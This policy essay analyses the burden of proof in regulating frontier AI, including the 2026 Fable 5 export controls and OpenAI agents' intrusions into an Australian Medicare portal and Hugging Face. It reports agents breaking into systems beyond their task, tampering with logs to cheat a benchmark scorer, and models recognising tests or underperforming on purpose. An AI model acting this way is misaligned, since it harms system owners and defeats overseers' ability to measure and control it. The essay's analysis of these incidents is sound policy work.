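Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. If the true rate hadn't changed, chance would still produce an improvement at least as large as the one from three to six about 18% of the time. If a law restricted models that succeeded more than half the time, the regulator would need nine successes out of ten to prove that a model was above the threshold.

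For a capability this serious, though, a legislature might well choose a much lower threshold, such as restricting any model that completes the attack in more than 5% of attempts. A model at that threshold would have only about a 1% chance of succeeding three or more times in ten attempts, so even the institute's earlier result would be enough. The state can prove its case with few tests when a safe model should almost never do what is being tested.

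A developer would have a much harder time proving the opposite. Failing all ten attempts would be weak evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 20% fails ten times in a row about 11% of the time. To show at the 5% level that the true success rate is below 5%, the developer would need 59 failures in a row. The institute estimated a cost of $46 per attempt for GLM-5.2, so 59 attempts would cost about $2,700 in computing, although the most advanced closed models may cost more.

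So computing costs don't look like the main obstacle for a public tester, at least on this test. The tester needs access to the model and people who can build a realistic network and get a model to perform at its best. The best performers on the UK range were closed models, and the institute could test them only because their developers agreed, which no British law required them to do. A tester also needs the developer to lift the safeguards that block hacking requests, or a low score might only show that the safeguards work.

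Developers can give one government access to a model while making another wait. The UK institute was already testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the EU had to ask for access for months before Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web. The Commission can now legally demand access to models that the Act covers, and a company that refuses risks a fine. CAISI can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, but not closed ones.

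If the state must prove danger, a developer can win the case by refusing to share its model. A law could address this by letting the agency presume that a model is dangerous if its developer withholds access. The burden of proof would shift only for developers that refused, and a developer confident in its model would have little reason to refuse.

### Private certifiers

Dean Ball has proposed another way to make up for the government's lack of expertise. Private organisations, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Certifiers could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies and change their tests much faster than a legislature can amend a law. This system would also answer Ball's objection to giving one licensing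 body so much power.

A voluntary certificate's effect on the burden of proof depends on what happens to developers without one. A certifier might refuse the model with 24 successes because the developer hadn't shown it to be below the threshold. The developer could still release it and accept a greater risk of being sued. The developer would have the burden of proof when seeking legal protection, but the state or an injured person would have it when trying to restrict the model or recover damages. The June version of SB 1047 would have made a certificate compulsory.

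The obvious weakness is that developers would choose and pay the certifiers, so a certifier known for strict tests might lose clients to a more lenient one. The government could withdraw a lenient certifier's authorisation, but noticing that the tests were poor would take some of the expertise it was trying to do without. However, the government would have fewer organisations to watch and could repeat a sample of each certifier's tests.

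The EU's rules for outside experts avoid part of this problem by having the Commission, rather than the developer, choose who evaluates a model. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership or management the expert shares with AI developers, and any contracts between them in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object if it thinks the expert isn't independent or qualified. But many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, so strict rules on independence could leave the Commission with very few experts to choose from.

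## The 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and due process

The EU set out its procedures for restricting a model before it had restricted one. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models with almost no procedure, under export-control law that it had never used in this way. This is an especially strong example for people who want the state to bear the burden of proof on due-process grounds, although most of their complaints would also apply if developers bore the burden.

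### From a voluntary framework to a shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told officials to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order did not define the threshold. The order also specified that nothing in the section covering these measures authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

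Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S.* The model was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic had given the government a preview, and the two had worked together to reduce the risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg's report on the letter, republished by News Times (2026), mentions threats of civil and criminal penalties. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched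 both models off worldwide, including for Americans.

On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of vetted users. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

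### What outsiders could check

Lutnick's letter cited export statutes but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. When he lifted them, he wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks with Anthropic ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls at the Commerce Department, gave a fuller explanation in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of other parts of the department and mentioned CAISI, which tests AI models for the government. Other departments hadn't reviewed the decision, and he said the law didn't require them to. He didn't disclose what the evaluators had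 measured or what result would have satisfied them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had told the company orally about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration and considered the software flaws that the model found there minor and already known. It added that other public models could find the same flaws, and that no tester had yet found a method that unlocked a wide range of Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to play the problem down, and its statement didn't include the evidence needed to check these claims.

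Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, but outsiders couldn't judge the severity of the bypass without the government's evaluation or the demonstration that Anthropic had reviewed. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting the controls. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they also asked whether unrestricted models had similar capabilities.

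That last question is about marginal risk, and the answer could have decided the case. If an unrestricted model could hack about as well as Fable with its safeguards bypassed, shutting Fable down made almost nobody safer, even if Fable was dangerous in itself.

The threshold matters just as much. Anthropic thought that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses, and that withdrawing models over a narrow bypass would halt almost all new releases. If the threshold is "no bypass exists", a regulator can prove a breach with one example, and no amount of testing can prove compliance. Putting the burden of proof on the regulator would then give developers very little protection.

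### Notice, evidence and a neutral decision

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Under the due-process argument, a company with a model on the market should receive notice of the rule, disclosure of the evidence, a hearing before a neutral decision-maker, and reasons for the decision.

Anthropic had poor notice of what the government required. Ten days before the controls, the president had disclaimed compulsory licensing, and no published rule specified how well a model's safeguards had to work. The government can tell developers the limit without publishing every test task, so the usual defence, that publishing security tests would help adversaries, doesn't justify withholding the standard. As De Mooy (2026) rightly points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, export rules have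 for decades published thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret.

The company also had little chance to respond. It could hardly have compared Fable with several other models in 90 minutes, even with full details of the bypass. Senior Anthropic staff could argue their case in talks with officials after the shutdown, but those officials belonged to the administration that had imposed the controls.

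Commerce evaluated the model, issued the order and decided when to lift it. American courts usually let one agency both investigate and decide, so this alone probably wouldn't have made the order unlawful. The arrangement looked worse because Anthropic was already suing the administration over a military contract. In a leader republished by Mint, The Economist criticised the government for seeming to make up rules as it went along, but thought fears of a grudge against Anthropic had eased after the government also appeared to make OpenAI limit a release.

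### The Mathews balancing test

Courts mainly use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports and his written answers, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Court weighed how much Eldridge stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake and how much further safeguards would reduce that risk, and how much those safeguards would burden the government. It ruled against him because written medical evidence was fairly reliable and he could still have a full hearing later and recover any benefits wrongly withheld.

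Anthropic had a great deal to lose, and nobody was going to compensate it or its customers for the lost days. Extra procedure also looks valuable. If officials had sent the evidence in writing and allowed a day for a reply, Anthropic could have tried to show that other models found the same flaws. Outsiders can't estimate how often such a reply would change the decision, but the extra step would be a very small burden.

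The due process argument must be weighed against the government's interest in acting quickly. If the bypass really did open up Fable's most dangerous abilities, attackers could have used that day to exploit them. Judges are reluctant to second-guess officials about such threats, and one who saw the secret evidence might have considered 90 minutes more than enough. The argument is stronger for the following 18 days, because an emergency can explain why Commerce acted before hearing from Anthropic, but not why the government offered no neutral review once the models were off.

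### Getting into court

Companies usually challenge regulators under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from that review. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the agency exceeded its legal powers, though judges rarely accept the second argument.

It might have had a better chance than usual here. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, found that the legal authorities cited in Lutnick's letter fitted the order badly. One was a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. Letting a foreigner in the United States use a model counts as an export only if it "releases" technology to them, and a chatbot's user never sees the model's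 weights or code. BIS had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, a method called distillation. The essay cast doubt on this argument because BIS doesn't treat the mere possibility of obtaining a technology as a release.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left much less for a court to decide.

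Even if Legion had won on that point, it wouldn't have established a right to a hearing. If Commerce had no power to restrict chatbot access, it couldn't have done so even after a fair trial. If Congress gave it that power, Legion's objection would no longer apply, but the objections about secret evidence would remain.

### Are models speech?

Some critics argue that restricting a model also restricts speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that people use AI for many kinds of expression that the First Amendment protects. It worries that a president could use the same powers against a company whose model seemed "too woke". The Harvard Law Review essay notes that export rules already exempt widely disseminated software, and that sanctions law exempts "informational materials". Both exemptions reflect the idea that people should have free access to information.

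A First Amendment argument could support the state-burden rule more strongly than due process can. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must bear the burden of proving a film unprotected, act within a short fixed period, and get a prompt decision from a judge. If courts treated the release of a model like the showing of a film, the Constitution would require something close to a state-burden rule.

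It is seriously doubtful that the *Freedman* rules would apply to restrictions on AI models. Courts haven't settled when a model's weights or answers count as speech, or whose speech they are. In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to apply the rules to a permit system for Chicago's parks because officials there weren't judging what people said. A government that restricted models for their hacking ability would claim that it wasn't judging speech either. That claim seems plausible for a tool that breaks into networks by itself, but weaker if officials restrict a model for explaining how networks work.

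A company can claim retaliation without proving that its model is speech, because the First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for its public statements. Anthropic had just called for new powers to block unsafe models, and it had publicly criticised the military's plans for its technology. But to win, it would have had to show that Commerce acted because of those statements, and the pressure on OpenAI makes that harder to believe.

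### A licence in all but name

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned a general release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the handling of GPT-5.6, the controls on Fable and the executive order's review framework as parts of one system. The liberal think tank argues that the government now decides what standards models must meet and when companies may release them, without authority from Congress.

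Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for this charge. When asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". According to Cato, Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't "cooperate". A review is barely voluntary if officials can shut down a company's models for skipping it.

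The charge is less certain when it comes to OpenAI's motives. The company may have agreed because it feared export controls, or because it shared some of the government's concerns about hacking. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders can't tell what the review requires. De Mooy writes that about 100 organisations had early access to models by then, under criteria that the government hasn't published.

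This arrangement is worse for a developer than an open licensing law in at least one respect. A licence applicant normally knows what it has to prove and can release its product once it has done so. Anthropic had let the government examine Fable in advance, but the government shut the model down three days after release.

Cato's main complaint is that the government doesn't have to publish its reasons or meet a stated threshold, so a company can't effectively challenge the result. Cato goes too far in claiming that the company can't go to court, since Legion did sue. But someone who doesn't know why officials restricted a model will have trouble proving them wrong.

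The two think tanks disagree about much else. The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate. It would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Some members of Congress have drafted bills on such powers. Neither think tank's complaint depends on which side would lose if the evidence about Fable were evenly balanced.

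### The Defense Department dispute

Anthropic had much more success with the due-process argument in its separate dispute with the Defense Department. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. This let the department keep Anthropic's products out of military contracts.

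On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the first designation in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. She thought Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the department had retaliated against it for its public statements and had denied it due process by giving it no notice and no chance to respond. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, she found that the government had failed to prove that Anthropic's conduct made it a supply-chain risk. The government appealed on 2 April. In late August Lin ruled for Anthropic on both constitutional claims and made the injunction permanent.

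The case over the second designation went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The department had skipped procedures the statute required before it could act, but the court called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the litigation was continuing in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

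The courts reached different results partly because they applied different statutes. The one Lin applied covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, while the one the D.C. Circuit applied covers a risk from "any person". The D.C. Circuit also asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because national security was involved. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that satisfied the court, which included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

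Neither case directly settles what the government owes a developer whose model it wants to take off the market, because both concern what the military and its contractors buy. The D.C. Circuit's approach should still worry supporters of the state-burden rule. If a court asked only whether an agency's finding of danger was reasonable, the agency could probably defend that finding with 24 successes out of 40, and perhaps with 21. The state would formally have the burden of proof, but most of the uncertainty would count against the developer. The benzene ruling similarly let OSHA use cautious assumptions once it had accepted its burden.

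### Fair procedure with the burden on the developer

Due process doesn't by itself require a state-burden rule. An American drug company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and an aircraft maker must show that a new design meets the safety standards. Both burdens are lawful. Eldridge had to prove that he was still disabled, and the Supreme Court didn't change that burden when it ruled on his right to a hearing. In *Lavine v. Milne*, another case from 1976, the Court remarked that outside criminal law, who bears the burden of persuasion isn't normally a constitutional matter.

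One exception is that a state must have clear and convincing evidence before it confines someone to a psychiatric hospital, because the person's freedom is at stake. Even a large company's interest in selling a model is much weaker.

Congress could therefore put the burden of proof on the developer and publish the threshold. The procedure would be fair if the developer saw the evidence, got a hearing before a neutral judge and received written reasons, even if it then lost with 24 successes out of 40. A secret rule that put the burden on the state might be less fair, because an official could meet that burden by privately concluding that 26 successes proved danger, and nobody could check the tasks.

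Supporters of the state-burden rule have a better case when a product is already on sale. People build businesses on a model, and withdrawing it takes away something they already use. Aviation law reflects this difference. An applicant who appeals the denial of a certificate bears the burden of proof, but the Federal Aviation Administration bears it when it tries to suspend or revoke a certificate. A similar AI law could put the burden on developers before release and on the state afterwards. The post-release rule would have little effect on open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them.

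### Acting first and hearing later

Emergencies need an intermediate rule that lets the government act on its own judgment but makes it prove its case if it is sued later. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago's health inspectors to seize and destroy poultry they judged rotten, without first giving the cold-storage company a hearing. The owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors had a defense only if a jury found that the food had been unfit.

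Modern safety laws give the owner a quicker review. The government can immediately suspend approval of a drug that presents an imminent hazard, but must then offer the maker an expedited hearing. When the FAA suspends a certificate in an emergency, the holder can appeal to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which has 60 days to decide. Commerce's order on Fable also took effect immediately, but no independent body had a deadline for deciding whether to keep it.

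A lower standard of proof makes sense for the first few days, because a small chance of great harm can justify a short pause even if it couldn't justify a permanent ban. The harm from a mistaken pause grows with its length, so a hearing on the third day that cleared a safe model would prevent five-sixths of the harm from an 18-day shutdown.

Such a law might let an agency order a pause for the model with 24 successes based on that result alone. The agency would then run 160 tasks, give the developer the results and try to convince a judge. It would probably have to finish in less than the three weeks CAISI spent on GLM-5.2, or the pause would last longer than the one in June.

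The law would also have to say what happens if the agency runs out of time. De Mooy proposes that a review of a new model have a fixed time limit and end in release, unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its grounds. The same default could apply to an emergency pause, which would then end if the agency did nothing. Lutnick's letter set the opposite default, since the licence requirement applied "until further notice" and Anthropic remained shut down for as long as the government was undecided.

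## OpenAI's agents and control over testing

In the dispute over Fable 5, the government had evidence that it kept from the developer, but usually the developer has the better evidence. It has the model, the logs of what the model did and the people who designed the tests, so a regulator that must prove danger has to get most of its proof from the company it wants to restrict. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that work through a task by themselves, often with internet access) broke into an Australian government website and into Hugging Face. Enough is now public about both break-ins to work out what a regulator could have proved, and when.

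### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent told to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which is based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament, reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

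Services Australia didn't notice the break-in. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August during a review of billions of test and training runs, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reported that OpenAI had begun the review partly because of the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

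The Australian government therefore heard nothing about the breach for 83 days. OpenAI didn't know about it for the first 53 days but did for the remaining 30. A regulator couldn't have proved anything about the breach in that time, because nobody outside OpenAI knew it had happened. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, he said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it.

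After 15 September, Services Australia could show that its portal had a flaw. It depended on OpenAI for all other information, including what instructions the agent had, which safeguards the agent lacked and how often similar agents had done the same thing elsewhere.

### Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face came to light much sooner because Hugging Face noticed it. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered it on 20 July. Willison adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

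OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the attack on 21 July. Hugging Face then published a post-mortem based on its own evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark that OpenAI was running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributed the attack mainly to an unreleased research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and operating under reduced safeguards.

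Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported jointly the same day in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research studies how to keep them under control.

| Date in 2026 | Logs | Unreleased model | Test design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June: Medicare break-in | OpenAI, plus any server logs at Services Australia | OpenAI | OpenAI |
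| 16 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI for the agents, Hugging Face for its own systems | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 21 July: OpenAI's admission | As on 16 July | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 26 August: the reports | As on 16 July, though three outsiders had studied some of OpenAI's | OpenAI | OpenAI, with a published account |
| 10 September: email to Services Australia | OpenAI, with an offer to share evidence | OpenAI | OpenAI |

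On 16 July a regulator could have proved that someone had broken into Hugging Face. Five days later it could have used OpenAI's admission to prove that OpenAI's models had done it. That one case would have been enough under a law restricting any model able to break into a real company's systems without human direction. It was also better evidence than a benchmark score, since the models had got past a real company's defences. Supporters of putting the burden of proof on the state can fairly point out that the regulator wouldn't have needed to forecast what the models might do.

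A threshold based on a success rate would have been much harder to apply, because outsiders can learn that a break-in happened but not how many attempts were made. Infobae counts at least four cases of access to Australian government sites. Dividing four by the billions of runs gives a tiny rate that isn't very useful, because most of those runs probably gave the agent no reason to break into anything. A regulator would want to know how often an agent forced its way in after a website had refused it, and only OpenAI could count that.

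Both break-ins also involved models that OpenAI had not released. A law that applied only at release would not have covered them, whichever side had the burden of proof.

### How a developer controls the evidence

A developer that tests its own model chooses the tests and how much effort to put into them, sets the terms for outside investigators, and decides what to publish. Each of these decisions lets it influence what a regulator can prove, even if it never falsifies a result.

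Choosing tests means deciding what to test for as well as how many tasks to run. The Medicare agent was looking up health spending, which nobody would have listed as a hacking test. A developer could have reported all its hacking scores without reporting how an agent behaved when a website refused its request, which mattered most in this case.

Elicitation is harder for an outsider to judge, because a low score could mean either that the model lacked the ability or that the testers stopped too early. Even honest engineers can stop too early. A company that wants to advertise a high programming score will probably keep improving its set-up until the score goes up, but it has little reason to do the same for a score that might get its model restricted.

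OpenAI's terms for METR and Redwood show how much access can vary. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI also chose the period they would study. Two sources titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* give different dates for this period: 7 to 13 July in Greenblatt (2026), and 26 June to 13 July in Redwood Research (2026).

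Neither period covered the origins of the problem. OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the intrusion, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before. The outsiders could study what the agents did in July, but they could not easily judge how training had produced it. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, with deep access to the developer's systems. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, though a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

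OpenAI deserves some credit for giving outsiders access, publishing a great deal, and offering to brief Services Australia and supply supporting evidence. But it could have refused to do any of this, and a rule of evidence can't depend on every developer being as forthcoming.

Developers control when they publish their findings. When OpenAI published its report on Hugging Face on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare break-in for two weeks, and it took another two weeks to tell Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Reassuring results are also hard to check. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found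 no similar intrusions into Australian sites. That may well be true, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's account.

### Models that recognise or cheat a test

A developer can test a model honestly and still get a misleading result because of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently. The model might refuse a dangerous request in a test, then carry out the same request for a customer. It might also deliberately perform worse on the test. In either case, the regulator would still get the wrong answer even if the developer handed over every log.

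Cheating causes a similar problem. Greenblatt writes that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board during the Hugging Face incident and tried to trick the benchmark's scorer, including by tampering with logs. A score from such a test is very weak evidence of how well a model can do the tasks. It may overstate the skill the test was supposed to measure and leave out the skill used to cheat.

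METR had this difficulty in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

If a law restricted any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold by one scoring method and well above it by the other two. Running more tasks would reduce the random error in each estimate, but the three would stay far apart because they measure different things. A regulator would prefer the highest figure and OpenAI the lowest, and each could defend its choice. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the law is about skill at the set tasks, but much less sense if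 it is about danger, since a model that can outwit its testers may be more dangerous than one that can't.

A legislature could settle this dispute by fixing the scoring method in advance. But it would have to anticipate the kinds of cheating, and a new model might find others.

### When a larger test makes things worse

The 40-task example assumes that the test is fair and that only chance can distort the score. Suppose the model's true success rate is 60%, above the 50% threshold, but weak elicitation makes it fail one in five of the tasks it could have solved. Its score will then average 48%.

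| Number of tasks | Regulator's chance of proving the model above 50% | Developer's chance of "proving" it below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 2% | about 7% |
| 160 | about 1.5% | about 12% |
| 640 | about 0.3% | about 25% |

These figures use the same 5% level, at which the regulator needs at least 26, 91 or 342 successes and the developer needs at most 14, 69 or 298. A larger test estimates the wrong number more precisely, so with 5,000 tasks the developer would "prove" compliance about 88% of the time.

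Had the test been fair, the regulator would have proved its case with 640 tasks more than 99.9% of the time, and the developer would have passed a 40-task test only about 0.1% of the time. So running more tasks, which helps with random error, can backfire when the error is systematic.

With 640 tasks, the developer-burden rule would still hold back this dangerous model about three times in four unless the safeguards were adequate, while the state-burden rule would almost always leave it unrestricted. But if the elicitation is a little worse, so that the model fails a third of the tasks it would otherwise complete, the score averages 40% and the developer passes the 640-task test almost every time. Biased testing can therefore defeat both rules, and a law that only moved the burden of proof would leave the developer with the same reason to test badly.

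A regulator that knew the size of the bias could correct for it. If it knew that weak elicitation had reduced the model's successes by a fifth, it could compare the score with 40% instead of 50%. It would then prove its case about 99% of the time with 640 tasks. But finding out how much ability a test missed requires running a better test, or at least examining how the developer ran this one.

### Volkswagen's certificates

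Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years under a law that put the burden of proof on manufacturers. The US Clean Air Act required car makers to get a certificate from EPA before selling a new model, and the makers supplied most of the test results. Volkswagen installed software in almost half a million American diesel cars. The software recognised the official test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. EPA said in its September 2015 notice of violation that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

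Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and they published their results in 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted to the software only after the EPA and California's air regulator refused to certify its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

Putting the burden of proof on Volkswagen didn't prevent the fraud, because the company met it with false evidence. But once independent measurement exposed the problem, the burden let regulators withhold the next certificate without first proving that anyone had cheated. If the burden had been on the regulators, Volkswagen could have kept selling new diesels while the EPA tried to find out what was wrong with them.

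Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The researchers could also rent a car and measure its exhaust, as anyone can, but outsiders can't normally remove a closed AI model's safeguards, train it further or run it at all before release.

### The case for putting the burden on developers

The most practical argument for a developer-burden rule is that the developer can resolve doubt about a model more easily than anyone else. Because doubt counts against the developer under this rule, it has a reason to run 160 tasks instead of 40. It also has a reason to make the model's success rate come out low, but a regulator that finds the testing inadequate can reject the result without first establishing the true rate.

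This argument doesn't depend on a catastrophe being likely. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses the precautionary principle to argue that states have a duty under international law to act even though scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. A sceptic can reject that argument and still accept that whoever holds the logs should explain them.

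*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that regulators set an acceptable level for each kind of risk and that developers show they are below it. The proposal covered developing a model as well as deploying it, so it could have applied to OpenAI's unreleased agents. One of its precedents was nuclear power, where a reactor's designer must show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

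Wasil and colleagues' illustrative limit for AI-enabled biological weapons is a risk of 1 in 100,000. Nobody can measure a catastrophic risk that small by running tests. Even for a harmless failure that testers could safely provoke, they would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show, at the 5% level, that it happens less than once in 100,000 trials. Nuclear engineers can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable set of components with known failure rates. Wasil and colleagues hoped that developers could also use evidence from inside a model, but conceded in 2024 that this kind of research had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a claim of safety. A regulator that enforced such limits strictly might have to block every frontier model, and looser enforcement could mean accepting risk estimates that nobody could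 check.

A safety case is a more workable way to impose the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer states how safe it claims the system is, its reasoning, the evidence for each step and the conditions under which the claim holds. Energy and transport companies began writing safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s showed that firms could follow detailed design rules without examining the overall danger.

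The developer of the model with 24 successes couldn't convincingly argue that the model was incapable of the dangerous task, but could still argue that its safeguards would stop people from using the capability. A score of 48% on 640 tasks doesn't show the assumptions behind it, so a reviewer could ask how the testers had prompted the model, which tools it had, and why anyone should think that a determined attacker would do no better. Buhl and colleagues' sample case also allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for some extra training.

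The OpenAI incidents would have been a good subject for such a review. OpenAI says in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. If OpenAI had needed a safety case for internal research, it would have had to explain beforehand why it was running capable agents without those guardrails. It might have given a plausible explanation, and a reviewer might have accepted it.

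Critics also say that safety cases can give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and review, a weakness that Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they work. Regulators would also need enough capable reviewers, so the shortage of expertise that critics cite against licensing applies to safety cases too.

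### Compulsory access

Defenders of a state-burden rule can accept nearly all of this and propose a different remedy, which is to make developers share their evidence.

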